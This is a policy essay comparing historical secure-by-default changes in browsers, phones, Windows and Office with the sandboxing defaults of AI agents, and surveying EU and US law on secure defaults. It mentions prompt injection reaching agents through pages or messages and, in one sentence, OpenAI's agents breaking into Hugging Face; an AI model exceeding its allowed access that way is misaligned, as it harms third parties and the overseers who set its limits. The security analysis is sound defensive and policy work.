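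Vendors of ordinary software release patches sooner once a vulnerability is public. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) studied how long vendors took to release patches, using records from CERT, an American center that coordinates disclosure, and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities. After a vulnerability became public, a vendor that hadn't yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment as before. Vendors also patched severe vulnerabilities faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones.

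For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day, half of its patches would arrive within about 69 days. If disclosure raised that daily chance to 2.5%, half would arrive within about 27 days.

The effect may be much less useful when the missing protection is a design choice. Suppose a vendor believes its product works as intended, and the chance that it makes a change on any given day is 0.05% (an invented figure). Even if that chance were two and a half times as high, there would still be a 50% chance of no change after a year and a half. The study also covered vulnerabilities that an ordinary patch was expected to fix, and a new default sandbox is harder for a vendor to introduce than a patch.

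Publicity has still led vendors to act in some agent cases. Anthropic began to fix the weakness behind Cowork's January leak only after PromptArmor disclosed it publicly. Google filed its bug for Antigravity on the day Mindgard published, although it had already reopened the report. In both cases, the vendor could fix the problem without removing anything most users wanted.

Publicity has had less effect on defaults that vendors defend. OpenClaw's sandbox stayed off by default even after the exposed installations made news. Its maintainers did not think the default needed a patch, although the 2010 results would predict a quick one because OpenClaw is open source.

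## How did browsers, phones and office software come to be isolated by default?

Publicity about a single flaw seldom persuades a vendor to change a default it defends, but some well-known defaults did change. Browsers used to run with all of the user's permissions, Windows XP came with its firewall off, and Office would run a program inside a downloaded document after one click. The companies often had the stricter setting, or a plan for it, well before they turned it on for everyone. They seem to have waited until the open default was hurting them more than complaints about a strict one would.

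| Software | Old default | New default | Date of change | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | Websites could open a dialog to install a program | Dialog hidden until the user asks for it | August 2004 | Some sites had to adapt |
| Windows XP | Firewall off | Firewall on | August 2004 | Some programs lost functions |
| Chrome | None (new browser) | Page code runs in a sandbox | 2008 | Plug-ins left outside |
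| Mac App Store | Sandbox optional | Sandbox required for new apps | June 2012 | Some developers had to drop features or leave |
| Chrome on desktop | Different sites could share a process | Each process holds one site | July 2018 | 9–13% more memory |
| Office on Windows | One click ran a downloaded file's macros | Macros blocked | July 2022 to January 2023 for the main apps | Companies had to find and approve the macros they used |

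The firewall limits which connections reach a computer, and the macro block stops a program from starting. Neither is a sandbox, but both are hard limits that broke things people used, so their vendors faced much the same decision as the maker of an agent.

### Internet Explorer's dialogs

ActiveX controls were programs that a website could install through Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, if the user approved the installation in a dialog. Microsoft's *XP SP2 RC1*, a post by an engineer, describes how malicious sites abused this dialog. If the user clicked no, the page displayed a message telling them to install the control, then opened the same dialog again. The user couldn't close the browser or leave the page while a dialog was open, and the engineer wrote that most people eventually clicked yes "just to get on with their lives."

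In Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, a large free update, Microsoft stopped showing the dialog by default. Internet Explorer instead blocked the installation and displayed a thin bar at the top of the page. The dialog appeared only if the user clicked the bar, according to Microsoft's *IE in XP SP2 (Part 2)*. If the user did nothing, the installation stayed blocked. The engineers called the balance between stopping bad sites and breaking good ones "a very fine line" and warned web developers that some sites would have to change.

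An installed ActiveX control still had all its old access. Microsoft began to limit the browser itself in Internet Explorer 7, which it was preparing in 2006. On Windows Vista, Protected Mode would let the browser write only to a few folders of its own (Directions on Microsoft, *IE7 Security and Application Compatibility*, 2006). Windows XP users did not get Protected Mode because it depended on changes to the operating system. The new browser also disabled most ActiveX controls until the user enabled them, and Microsoft told developers in *Security and Compatibility with IE7* that they might need to update their code.

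Competition from Firefox, a new rival to Internet Explorer, probably helped. In *A Slow Death for ActiveX?*, Seltzer (2006) attributed many of Internet Explorer 7's improvements to Microsoft's willingness to copy Firefox or drop its own ideas. Microsoft's *IE7 Security in Brief* presents the changes as a response to complaints that the browser was too closely tied to Windows and that ActiveX controls had too much privilege.

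### Chrome's sandbox

Google launched Chrome in 2008 with a sandbox turned on for everyone. Most browsers at the time ran as a single program, so an attacker who exploited one flaw in Firefox 3 or Safari 3.1 could typically do anything the user could. Internet Explorer's Protected Mode stopped an attacker from writing to the user's files but not from reading them.

Chrome split its work between a rendering engine, which reads the page and runs its code, and a browser kernel, which handles files and the network. Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) describes how Google confined the rendering engine on Windows. Every Windows program carries a token that lists its rights. Chrome removes the rights from the rendering engine's token and makes Windows check each request twice. The second check always fails because it uses a list containing only a user who never has permission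 for anything. OpenAI's first Windows sandbox for Codex used a similar double check 17 years later.

To estimate how much Chrome's sandbox would have helped, Barth, Jackson and Reis, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, examined the flaws that Microsoft, Mozilla and Apple had patched in their browsers in the year to July 2008. Of the 54 that let an attacker run code, 38, or 70%, would have fallen inside the sandbox. All three worked on Chrome for Google, and they acknowledge that counting flaws is a crude measure. They also explain that more sandboxing would have gained little, because most of the code-execution flaws in the part of the browser outside the sandbox came from requests that it had to be able to make to the operating system.

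By including the sandbox, Google got a new browser that was safer than its rivals and still worked with existing websites. Barth and colleagues rejected stricter research designs because users would not accept a browser that broke pages. Chrome passed 99% of 10,115 compatibility tests, and the team manually checked the 500 most popular sites and fixed the problems they found.

The browser sandbox preserved compatibility partly by leaving some things out. Plug-ins such as Flash Player, which played video and games, ran outside it with the user's full permissions because they were built to use the microphone, webcam and disk. The sandbox also didn't separate one website from another, so an attacker who took over the rendering engine could still collect the cookies for every site the user had logged in to.

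Other browser makers followed over the next decade. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) reports that many browsers by then rendered pages in sandboxed processes, but Edge, Safari and Firefox still did not run different sites in separate processes.

### Site Isolation

Chrome's engineers had worked for years to make each process hold pages from only one site, so that a compromised process would have no data from other sites to steal. Google first offered this feature, called Site Isolation, as an experimental option for companies in Chrome 63. Google's *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (July 11, 2018) announced that Chrome 67 had turned it on by default on Windows, Mac, Linux and Chrome OS.

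The discovery of Spectre had made the work urgent. Spectre is a family of attacks that exploit how processors predict what a program will do next, and some of them let a web page read data belonging to other sites in the same process. Reis and colleagues point out that these attacks don't require a bug in the browser. Google therefore couldn't keep the old design and patch flaws as they appeared, the usual approach of vendors that sell first and fix later.

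Site Isolation took almost 450,000 lines of code, because Chrome had to display a single page whose parts came from several processes. At launch, Google estimated that it would increase Chrome's memory use by 10 to 13%, according to eWeek's *Google Makes 'Site Isolation' the Default Setting in Chrome Browser*. Reis and colleagues later measured an increase of 9 to 13% and found that pages took less than 2.25% longer to load.

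Google also separated pages less than it could have. Two addresses within the same site can share a process, because finer separation would break pages that change their own address label, which happens in up to 13.4% of page loads. Google limited Site Isolation further on Android phones to save resources. When it arrived there in Chrome 77, it covered only sites where users enter passwords, according to Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019). gHacks' *Firefox's Project Fission* reported that Mozilla had begun a similar project for Firefox by early 2019 but had set no release date.

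### The iPhone and the Mac

Apple ran each outside developer's iPhone app in its own sandbox from the day it opened the App Store in 2008. There were no existing apps for the sandbox to break, so Apple never had to change the default. Ordinary users had no approved way to install apps from anywhere else, so a developer who refused the sandbox couldn't reach iPhone customers. In the worked example of a vendor deciding whether to ship early, a rule like this reduces the revenue from shipping without a sandbox to zero, so the vendor has no financial reason to do it, whatever the deadline.

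Apple also tried to require sandboxing on the Mac, where developers had been selling unrestricted programs for years. AppleInsider's *Apple extends Mac App Store sandboxing restriction deadline to June 1* reports that Apple had meant to impose the requirement when the Mac App Store opened in early 2011, but gave developers until November, then until March 1, 2012, and finally until June 1.

Apple's own tools were part of the reason for the delay. A sandboxed Mac app needs an entitlement, a declared permission, for each protected resource it uses, and Apple was still adding entitlements in early 2012. Apple said the last extension of the deadline would give developers time to use the new ones. MacRumors' *Apple Extends Deadline for Sandboxing of Mac App Store Apps to June 1* (2012) also mentions continued uncertainty about how the rule would affect apps' functions.

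Even after the June deadline, Apple let developers of existing Mac App Store apps keep submitting bug fixes without a sandbox and invited those with technical problems to contact it, according to the notice reproduced in iClarified's *Apple Extends Mac App Store Sandboxing Deadline to June 1st* (2012).

Some developers left the store rather than comply. Atlassian would have had to remove features from Sourcetree, its app for managing code, so it announced in *Between a rock and a hard place* that it would stop updating the app in the store and offer new versions free from its own website. Sourcetree kept those features and its full access to users' machines.

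Much of the difference between the two platforms comes from whether developers could reach users without Apple's store. Apple could refuse to distribute an unsandboxed program, but Mac developers who didn't want a sandbox could leave the Mac App Store and still reach Mac users in other ways. iPhone developers couldn't leave the App Store without leaving the iPhone.

### Windows and the cost of stopping work

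On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates told Microsoft's employees in a memo that when they had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security". Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) attributes the memo to a series of attacks that included the worms Code Red, Nimda and "I Love You". Gates's reason was commercial, as insecurity had begun to cost Microsoft sales. He wrote in the memo, which Microsoft has published, that new features wouldn't matter unless customers trusted the software, and that companies were moving slowly into online business because existing systems weren't good enough.

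Microsoft then stopped developing Windows while its engineers learned to write secure code and searched for flaws. That July, Gates said the company had expected this to take 30 days. It took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*. InternetNews reports that more than 8,500 engineers took part, while Microsoft (2003) puts the number at more than 11,000 and the length at 10 weeks. A Microsoft security lead told DevX that the teams behind Office, SQL Server and other products had also stopped work for one to two months each.

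Most of that money went into finding bugs rather than isolation, but Microsoft also changed its defaults. It had typically turned a feature on if there was any chance a customer might want it. In Windows Server 2003, it disabled or restricted more than 20 services, including its web server, which many customers hadn't known they were running. Microsoft also wanted to remove some old features, but customers still depended on them, so it turned them off instead.

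The firewall in Windows XP shows how little an optional protection can achieve. Users had to run a wizard or search through the network settings to turn it on, and Andersen and Abella (2004) concede in *Part 2* of Microsoft's guide to Service Pack 2 that many found this too difficult. Turning it on could also disable functions users wanted, such as printer sharing, according to eWeek's *Windows XP SP2*.

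On August 11, 2003, a worm called Blaster began spreading between Windows computers. It infected machines that lacked a patch released about a month earlier, without the user doing anything. By August 14, Microsoft reportedly planned to turn the firewall on in new copies of Windows XP (Bekker, 2003, *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster*). Andersen and Abella later wrote that a default firewall would have greatly reduced the worm's impact, even on computers without the patch.

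The plan to enable the firewall in Service Pack 2 may be slightly older than the Blaster worm. In *Programming Windows*, an interview with people who worked on the service pack, one of them recalls that the first plan was simply to "enable the firewall" and ship. He places that plan before executive meetings that began after about June or July 2003. If he remembers the dates correctly, Blaster made an existing plan urgent.

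Existing customers still waited a year for the service pack. It slipped from 2003 to August 2004 as Microsoft added much more than the firewall, according to eWeek's *Microsoft to Roll Out XP SP2 in August*. Part of the work was making the firewall tolerable. In earlier versions, a program had to open its own gaps in the firewall and close them afterwards. The new version kept a list of approved programs, opened a gap only while one of them needed it, and could limit file and printer sharing to the local network.

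The update still broke some software. Virus Bulletin (2004) noted that this included several antivirus and firewall products, although their makers had had months to test the update. Microsoft accepted the complaints and kept the firewall on.

### Office macros

Macros are small programs stored inside Office documents. Businesses use them to automate reports and forms, but criminals also use them to install malware. Until 2022, Office disabled the macros in a downloaded file, but users could run them with one click on a button marked "Enable content".

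This default lasted for 20 years after Gates's memo. In early 2022, attackers started with Word macros or zipped JavaScript files in 82% of the incidents that the security company Expel classed as leading up to ransomware, according to IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022). The article also cites Netskope, another security company, which found that 31% of the malware downloads it blocked were Office files. The 82% figure combines two methods, so it doesn't show what share of the incidents started with macros.

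Under the new default, the warning has no button to enable the macros. A user who wants them must open the file's properties in Windows and tick a box. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* dates the first preview to April 12, 2022. Microsoft withdrew the change in early July, saying the withdrawal was temporary and followed "user feedback", as quoted in ThreatDown's *Microsoft appears to be rolling back Office Macro blocking* (2022). It began rolling the block out again on July 27, and the last group of business customers received it in January 2023.

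Before the change, only organizations on the enterprise edition of Microsoft's subscription could block these macros with a policy setting, so the new default mattered most to smaller firms on the business edition. Large companies had to find the macros they relied on, then sign them or move them to trusted locations.

Microsoft probably kept the old default for so long because its customers would have noticed broken spreadsheets at once and blamed Microsoft, while the harm from an infection fell mainly on whoever clicked the button. Agent vendors are in a similar position when users accept a trust prompt. In 2022 Microsoft kept a way around the block but made it slower than clicking through, whereas all four coding agents that Adversa AI tested preselected the option to trust a stranger's folder.

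### Do agents face the same pressures?

Large incidents led to isolation fastest where engineers had already built much of it. Google had been building Site Isolation before Spectre, and Microsoft already had a firewall it could turn on. Claude Code and OpenClaw already include finished sandboxes that are off by default, so a serious attack on their users could change those defaults within weeks. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its own research systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

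But an attack on agents might put less pressure on vendors than Blaster did. Blaster infected computers without users clicking on anything, while an agent's vendor can usually point to something the user approved. A worm that crashes computers is also much harder to miss than a leaked password.

**Agent vendors also compete on security.** Brave, for example, promotes its separate browser profile. Chrome's sandbox took away almost nothing that users could see, but Brave's profile keeps the agent from using the user's logins, so a rival can win customers by giving its agent that access. Competition is more likely to encourage sandboxing in coding agents, where a sandbox can also reduce permission prompts.

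**Gatekeepers** are the weakest parallel at present. Apple and Microsoft control the operating systems that most coding agents run on, but developers can download an agent directly, just as Atlassian's customers could download Sourcetree. Most ordinary desktop programs still run with their user's permissions because no one with the power to refuse them has required isolation. Microsoft could require agents built for Windows to use the separate accounts it has been testing, but that wouldn't apply to an agent installed as an ordinary program.

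A company that sells access to a model could try to serve only agents that run in a sandbox. It would struggle to enforce this because it receives the agent's text but can't see the user's computer. It would also turn away paying customers. Apple could turn developers away from the iPhone because they had no other way to reach its users.

**Business customers** both encourage and delay isolation by default. Their reluctance to trust Windows helped prompt Gates's memo, but their old programs and macros slowed the changes that followed. Vendors tend to give them an administrator's setting first, as with Site Isolation and the macro policy, and a company that can protect itself this way has less reason to demand a new default for everyone. Companies may also want oversight as much as isolation, as their complaints about Cowork's opaque virtual machine suggest.

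### What an agent has to reach

The older protections worked because most software could do its job without the access they blocked. A web page doesn't need the user's disk, and a home computer seldom needs incoming connections that its users didn't request. But a prompt injection usually arrives in a page or message that the user asked the agent to read, so a firewall that blocks unsolicited traffic won't stop it.

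Chrome's designers made choosing a file count as permission to share it. When a user picks a photo to upload, Chrome doesn't ask again, and the page gets only that photo. Choosing a folder for Cowork is similar but grants much broader access, since the agent can read everything in the folder for as long as it stays connected. Limiting access to an inbox is harder still, because the user would have to read the messages to pick out the safe ones, which is the work they wanted the agent to do.

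Site Isolation would help even less. It keeps a bank's data away from another site's code, but an agent comparing a bill in the user's email with a bank statement has to read both. The useful boundary is around the task, so somebody has to decide what the task includes. Google tries to do this for Chrome's agent with lists of permitted sites, which rely partly on a model's judgment.

A coding agent fixing a bug is much closer to a web page, because most of its work fits inside one folder. Its connectors are more like the plug-ins of 2008, which Google left outside the sandbox so that they would keep working. That exception shrank partly because, as Reis and colleagues note, Flash and other plug-ins were disappearing from the web. Connectors are already common, and agent vendors can't count on them disappearing too.

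## What have laws on secure defaults changed, and do they reach agents?

A legislature can set terms for every vendor in a market, as Apple did for every iPhone developer. The first laws on secure defaults covered connected devices such as cameras and routers, and they don't apply to agents that people download. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require vendors to make new software they bring to the EU market secure by default, including most agents that people install. The Act doesn't mention agent sandboxes, so regulators and courts will have to decide what a secure default means for an agent.

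| Rule | Applies from | Main requirement | Agents it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB-327 | January 2020 | Reasonable security features | None; devices only |
| UK product security regime | April 2024 | No shared default passwords, a contact for reports, a stated update period | None; devices only |
| EU radio equipment rules | August 2025 | Protection of networks, personal data and payments | None; devices only |
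| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | September 2026 | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Most installed agents |
| EU Product Liability Directive | December 2026 | Compensate people whom a defective product harms | Installed and hosted agents |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | December 2027 | Secure by default, no known exploitable vulnerabilities | Most newly released installed agents |

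### Connected devices

Many early connected devices shipped with the same password, and in 2016 malware called Mirai used such passwords to take over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers. California's SB-327 requires makers of connected devices to include "reasonable" security features. A device that people can log in to from outside the local network meets this standard if it has a unique password or makes the owner set a new one before first use.

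The UK regime bans passwords shared across a product line. It also requires manufacturers to publish a contact for vulnerability reports and state how long they will provide security updates. The EU's rules for internet-connected radio equipment are broader and require protection for networks, personal data and payments. Manufacturers can show compliance by following technical standards, but the European Commission limited this option for devices that let the user go without a password, because it did not consider an optional password enough protection.

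Anyone can check whether a device follows a password rule by unpacking it and switching it on. It is harder to measure how much safer the rule made devices, because manufacturers often sell the same models worldwide, which leaves no clean comparison group, and older devices stay in use for years.

None of these laws covers an agent on a laptop. SB-327 does not make device makers responsible for unrelated software that a user adds, and the UK regime exempts ordinary laptops and desktop computers.

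### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, if it is supplied commercially in the EU. A free product can count as commercial, so a vendor can't avoid the Act by giving away an agent that brings in subscribers.

The vendor must first assess the product's security risks in writing, considering foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. It must then design the product to meet a list of requirements, so far as they apply to those risks. The product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on the market, and its default configuration must be secure unless the product is tailor-made for a business customer that agrees to something else. The product must also limit the ways an attacker could get in, reduce the impact of an incident, and process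 only the data it needs.

Before release, the vendor must show that the product conforms. After release, it must fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. It also needs a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for vulnerability reports. Tenable struggled to find such an address for Copilot Chat.

A company that breaks the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €250 million. A vendor that learns its product doesn't comply must correct, withdraw or recall it. Authorities can also carry out coordinated inspections, including of products bought under a cover identity. An inspector could install an agent bought this way and check whether its sandbox is on.

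In July 2026, the European Commission approved guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, vendors must meet the Act's standard and may not judge risks by their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. A vendor following this guidance could not use a launch date or a rival's product to justify a missing protection.

The guidance is not binding, and cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that it changed none of the Act's obligations or dates. The same month, the Commission drafted an amendment giving standards bodies more time, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*. A vendor that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the Act, but the last general standards are now due on October 30,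 2027, six weeks before the main duties begin, which leaves vendors little time to adapt.

### Does a secure default have to include a sandbox?

The Act describes results and leaves the methods to vendors. A vendor could argue that permission prompts or a classifier make its agent secure enough by default, and that a sandbox would stop the product from working as intended.

Permission prompts will be difficult to defend as the only safeguard, because the risk assessment has to cover foreseeable human behavior. Anthropic's research shows that many users bypass the prompts and that paid testers rarely refused a clearly dangerous command, so a vendor can hardly treat careless approval as unforeseeable.

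A classifier is easier to defend, since Anthropic's classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. But it doesn't limit the damage from actions it misses, and the Act also requires vendors to reduce the impact of incidents. The wording therefore favours isolation, although a vendor might satisfy a regulator with narrower credentials, backups or a limit on outgoing data instead of a full sandbox.

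The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities applies on the basis of the risk assessment, and Orrick explains that the Commission accepts that some risk will remain. A very literal reading would ignore this and could keep all agents off the market, because every vendor knows that prompt injection can work against its agent. If the available measures can't deal with a risk adequately, the vendor may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For an agent, this could mean restricting what a successful injection can reach.

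More specific flaws would be hard to excuse. From December 2027, a new product could well break the law if it had a flaw like the one behind Cowork's January leak, which Anthropic knew about before launch.

The Act could also make it harder for vendors to dismiss a vulnerability report by saying that the product works as intended. It defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and a deliberate design can have a weakness. Vendors could still reply that the user accepted the risk, as Anthropic and GitHub have done, but they would have to persuade a regulator as well as the researcher who sent the report.

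The Act does not stop users from switching off a sandbox afterwards. A developer who needs an unrestricted agent could still have one, but would have to choose it.

### A coding agent, an AI browser and a cloud agent

A coding agent that developers download is software under the Act. It would probably fall into the default category, in which vendors may assess their own products. Codex and Claude Code depend on models that run on their vendors' servers. The Act treats such remote processing as part of the product if the vendor is responsible for the remote software and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. If an editor such as Cursor uses another company's model, that company's service is probably not part of the product, but the editor's vendor would still be responsible for what its own software lets the model do.

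The Act is stricter on AI browsers than on ordinary software because it lists browsers as "important" products, which need a more demanding assessment. A product's core function determines its category, so Chrome and Comet still count as browsers with an agent added. Orrick notes that if an official standard covers only the core function, the vendor may still assess the whole product itself, as long as it addresses the risks of the other functions. A standard written for ordinary browsing might therefore leave the vendor to judge the safety of the agent, which is the riskiest part.

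The Cyber Resilience Act also covers browser extensions, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, so it applies to Claude for Chrome. But an extension that adds an agent to someone else's browser probably doesn't count as a browser, so it may get the lighter assessment. Coding tools with built-in browsers probably will too, because including an "important" component doesn't make the whole product "important" under the act. The browser flaws that Forever Security found in Codex, Cursor and other tools in October 2026 suggest that this distinction doesn't match the risk very closely.

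A cloud agent that people use only through a website is generally outside the Act. Other EU rules on network security cover many cloud companies, but they concern how a company manages its systems rather than a product's defaults. If the same agent comes with a desktop or phone app, the Act covers the app and any remote processing by the vendor that the app needs to work. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) advises companies to assess whether each remote component is necessary for the product or an extra cloud feature.

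Claude Cowork could fall on either side of this line, depending on how someone uses it. A cloud session that reads local folders through Anthropic's desktop app seems to belong to a covered product, while a session that someone starts and finishes on the web may not. The distinction makes some sense for files but much less for accounts, because a hosted agent can leak emails as easily as an installed one.

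### Open-source agents

The Act largely exempts open-source software that nobody makes money from. Software loses the exemption if its vendor charges for it, and can lose it if the vendor uses it to sell other services or requires personal data for unrelated purposes. Codex CLI and Gemini CLI have openly published code, but their vendors use them to sell access to models, so the exemption probably doesn't apply.

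OpenClaw is much more likely to fall outside the main duties of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, even though its default is among the weakest. If its maintainers don't earn money from it, they may be free to leave the sandbox off by default. An organization that supports the development of open-source software meant for commercial use can count as a "steward", with lighter duties and no fines.

A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw would have to make the whole product comply with the Act and check that the open-source parts don't undermine its security. This would protect the company's customers, but not people who download the free version themselves.

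The exemption leaves a gap, but closing it would burden open-source developers. Many are volunteers with no income to pay for assessments, and some would stop publishing code if doing so made them responsible for every use of it.

### Previews and products already on sale

Vendors have launched several agents as previews, and the Act has a narrow exception for unfinished software. For a limited testing period, a vendor may release a version that doesn't comply, with a visible notice that it doesn't comply and is only for testing. The label "research preview" alone wouldn't meet the notice requirement. A preview that subscribers pay for and use in their daily work for months would also be hard to describe as a test.

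The larger exception covers products that reach the EU market before December 11, 2027. The main duties apply to them only if the vendor substantially modifies them after that date. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a March draft of the July guidance, gives an example for downloaded software. A company releases version 1.0.0 on January 1, 2028, and a minor update two weeks later. If a customer buys the updated version at the end of the month, it still counts as released on January 1.

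By the same reasoning, an agent released in November 2027 could reach new customers in 2029 without meeting the Act's main requirements, as long as its vendor made only minor changes. This gives vendors an extra reason to launch before the deadline.

Most agents will probably change in that time. A change is substantial if it alters the product's purpose or creates security risks that the vendor's assessment hadn't considered. Security fixes generally don't count, but giving a coding agent control of the user's browser might. Even then, Orrick reports that the vendor of an older product doesn't have to make all of it comply. If the new feature doesn't affect the command sandbox, the vendor may be able to leave that sandbox off.

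### Reporting attacks

The first duty, reporting, took effect on September 11, 2026, and covers older products. According to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a vendor must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notice for an incident.

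The vendor must also inform affected users, which makes it harder to fix an exploited flaw quietly. The duty continues after the vendor stops supporting the product, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, but it doesn't require the vendor to search its old products for problems.

Vendors would not have had to report most of the known weaknesses in agents as exploited vulnerabilities. Under the Act, a flaw counts as exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it on someone's system without permission, so a researcher's demonstration on their own computer does not qualify. Vendors may also never learn of a real attack, because an agent that leaks a password may show no sign of a fault.

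Vendors' notices could still fill a gap in what officials know. Every two years, ENISA must send a technical report on trends to a group of EU and national officials, and the first is due by September 2028. The Act doesn't require ENISA to publish that report, but ENISA must include relevant information from it in its broader report on the state of cybersecurity in the EU. If attackers are exploiting missing isolation in agents, these reports would be among the first official documents to record it. If ENISA found no such attacks, that would be only weak evidence of safety, because vendors may not notice them.

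### Liability for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive treats software as a product whether someone installs it or uses it over the internet, so it covers hosted agents that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

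The directive covers only some kinds of loss. If an agent destroys someone's family photos, they may be able to claim for the lost data. If it sends their private messages to a stranger, they can't claim under this directive for the breach of privacy alone, though other laws may help. Companies cannot claim at all, and the directive doesn't cover data that people use for their work. It therefore excludes many of the worst losses from a coding agent, such as leaked source code or cloud keys.

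The claimant also has to show that the product was defective. A court can presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Once the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties apply, failing to ship a secure default could support that presumption. Vendors can't use their terms of service to exclude liability under the directive, so a warning that the user accepts all risk would not defeat the claim.

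Both laws make the vendor bear a larger share of a loss, though by different amounts. A vendor can be fined even if nobody has suffered damage, but compensation depends on a person noticing the harm, tracing it to the agent and deciding that a claim is worth the trouble.

### Zoom and US enforcement

The United States has no general law like the Cyber Resilience Act, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, as it did against Zoom.

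In early 2020, the pandemic raised Zoom's daily meeting participants from about 10 million to more than 200 million, and strangers began breaking into meetings. On April 1, Zoom announced that it would stop developing new features for 90 days and have its engineers work on safety and privacy instead. Within days, it turned on two existing features, meeting passwords and waiting rooms, by default for many users.

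The FTC announced a settlement that November. It accused Zoom of misleading users about the strength of its encryption and secretly installing software that bypassed a protection in Apple's Safari browser. Zoom had to set up a security program, check its updates for security flaws and accept outside assessments every two years for 20 years. Zoom paid no fine, and two of the five commissioners objected that the settlement did nothing for the affected users.

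Zoom had changed its defaults seven months before the settlement, so the FTC's order can't have caused the change. Fear of legal action may have contributed, since New York's attorney general had questioned the company about its security that same week. Bad publicity and the risk of losing new customers probably mattered more. The order mainly kept someone checking on Zoom after the publicity had faded.

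A similar case against an agent vendor would be easiest if the vendor had promised a protection that didn't work. It would be much harder against OpenClaw, whose documentation states that sandboxing is off by default. The FTC can also call inadequate security unfair without any false promise, but it has to show that the practice is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid. A vendor would answer that consumers could have avoided the harm by turning the sandbox on.

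The Secure by Design pledge relies on publicity instead of penalties. The US cybersecurity agency CISA launched it in May 2024, and companies including Google and Microsoft signed it. Signers agree to work toward seven goals within a year, such as reducing default passwords and publishing a policy on vulnerability reports. None of the goals is to isolate software, so a vendor could meet all seven and still sell an agent with full access to the user's computer.

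### Rules and guidance aimed at AI

The EU's AI Act requires cybersecurity for "high-risk" AI systems, including protection against people who exploit a system's weaknesses to change how it behaves, which seems to include prompt injection. But a system counts as high-risk because of its purpose, such as screening job applicants, so an ordinary coding agent isn't high-risk just because it can delete its user's files.

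These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them to December 2027 through a set of changes called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* records that the same changes aligned the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act from August 2, 2026. The Cyber Resilience Act already let high-risk products covered by both laws satisfy the AI Act's requirement by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's own cybersecurity requirements. Defaults for agents are therefore likely to depend mostly on the Cyber Resilience Act.

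The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure those models and the computers that hold them. This protects the models from theft but does not protect a user's computer from an agent.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on securing AI agents, including how to limit and monitor what they can access. It announced an initiative on agent standards the next month. NIST can't force vendors to follow its guidance, but government agencies and large companies often write its recommendations into their contracts.

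Some authorities have instead restricted the people who use agents. In March 2026, Chinese authorities reportedly told government agencies and state-owned companies not to install OpenClaw on office computers. A ban like this can protect an organization quickly and without the maintainers' agreement, but it doesn't protect home users.

### Does law change what vendors do?

Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) provide the most direct evidence that laws can change how quickly vendors fix security flaws. In *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, they modeled how long vendors took to release patches, using records from two US vulnerability databases and information from vendors' websites. Vendors released patches faster under legislative pressure, and the researchers concluded that appropriate regulation can improve security. Vendors also patched flaws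 that exposed or corrupted data faster than flaws that made systems unavailable.

The study measured how quickly vendors repaired flaws, so it doesn't show that a law would get them to turn on a sandbox. Repairing a flaw is much easier than changing a default that users have built their work around. It is also difficult to separate the law's effect from other pressures. Customers are especially afraid of losing data, so vendors might hurry to fix flaws that put data at risk even without legislation.

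Laws aimed at vendors also can't help much if users don't install the fixes. *Upgraded software and embedded improvements* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2023) tracked the web server software of more than 150,000 medium and large US organizations from 2000 to 2018. About 76% of the organizations analyzed went at least six months without installing available updates for severe vulnerabilities. News of a severe flaw did not prompt them to update, but organizations that used cloud hosting updated sooner.

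A sandbox that is on from the first day needs no action from the user, which is a good argument for regulating defaults. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires automatic security updates by default where suitable. Neither measure fixes old copies that no longer receive updates.

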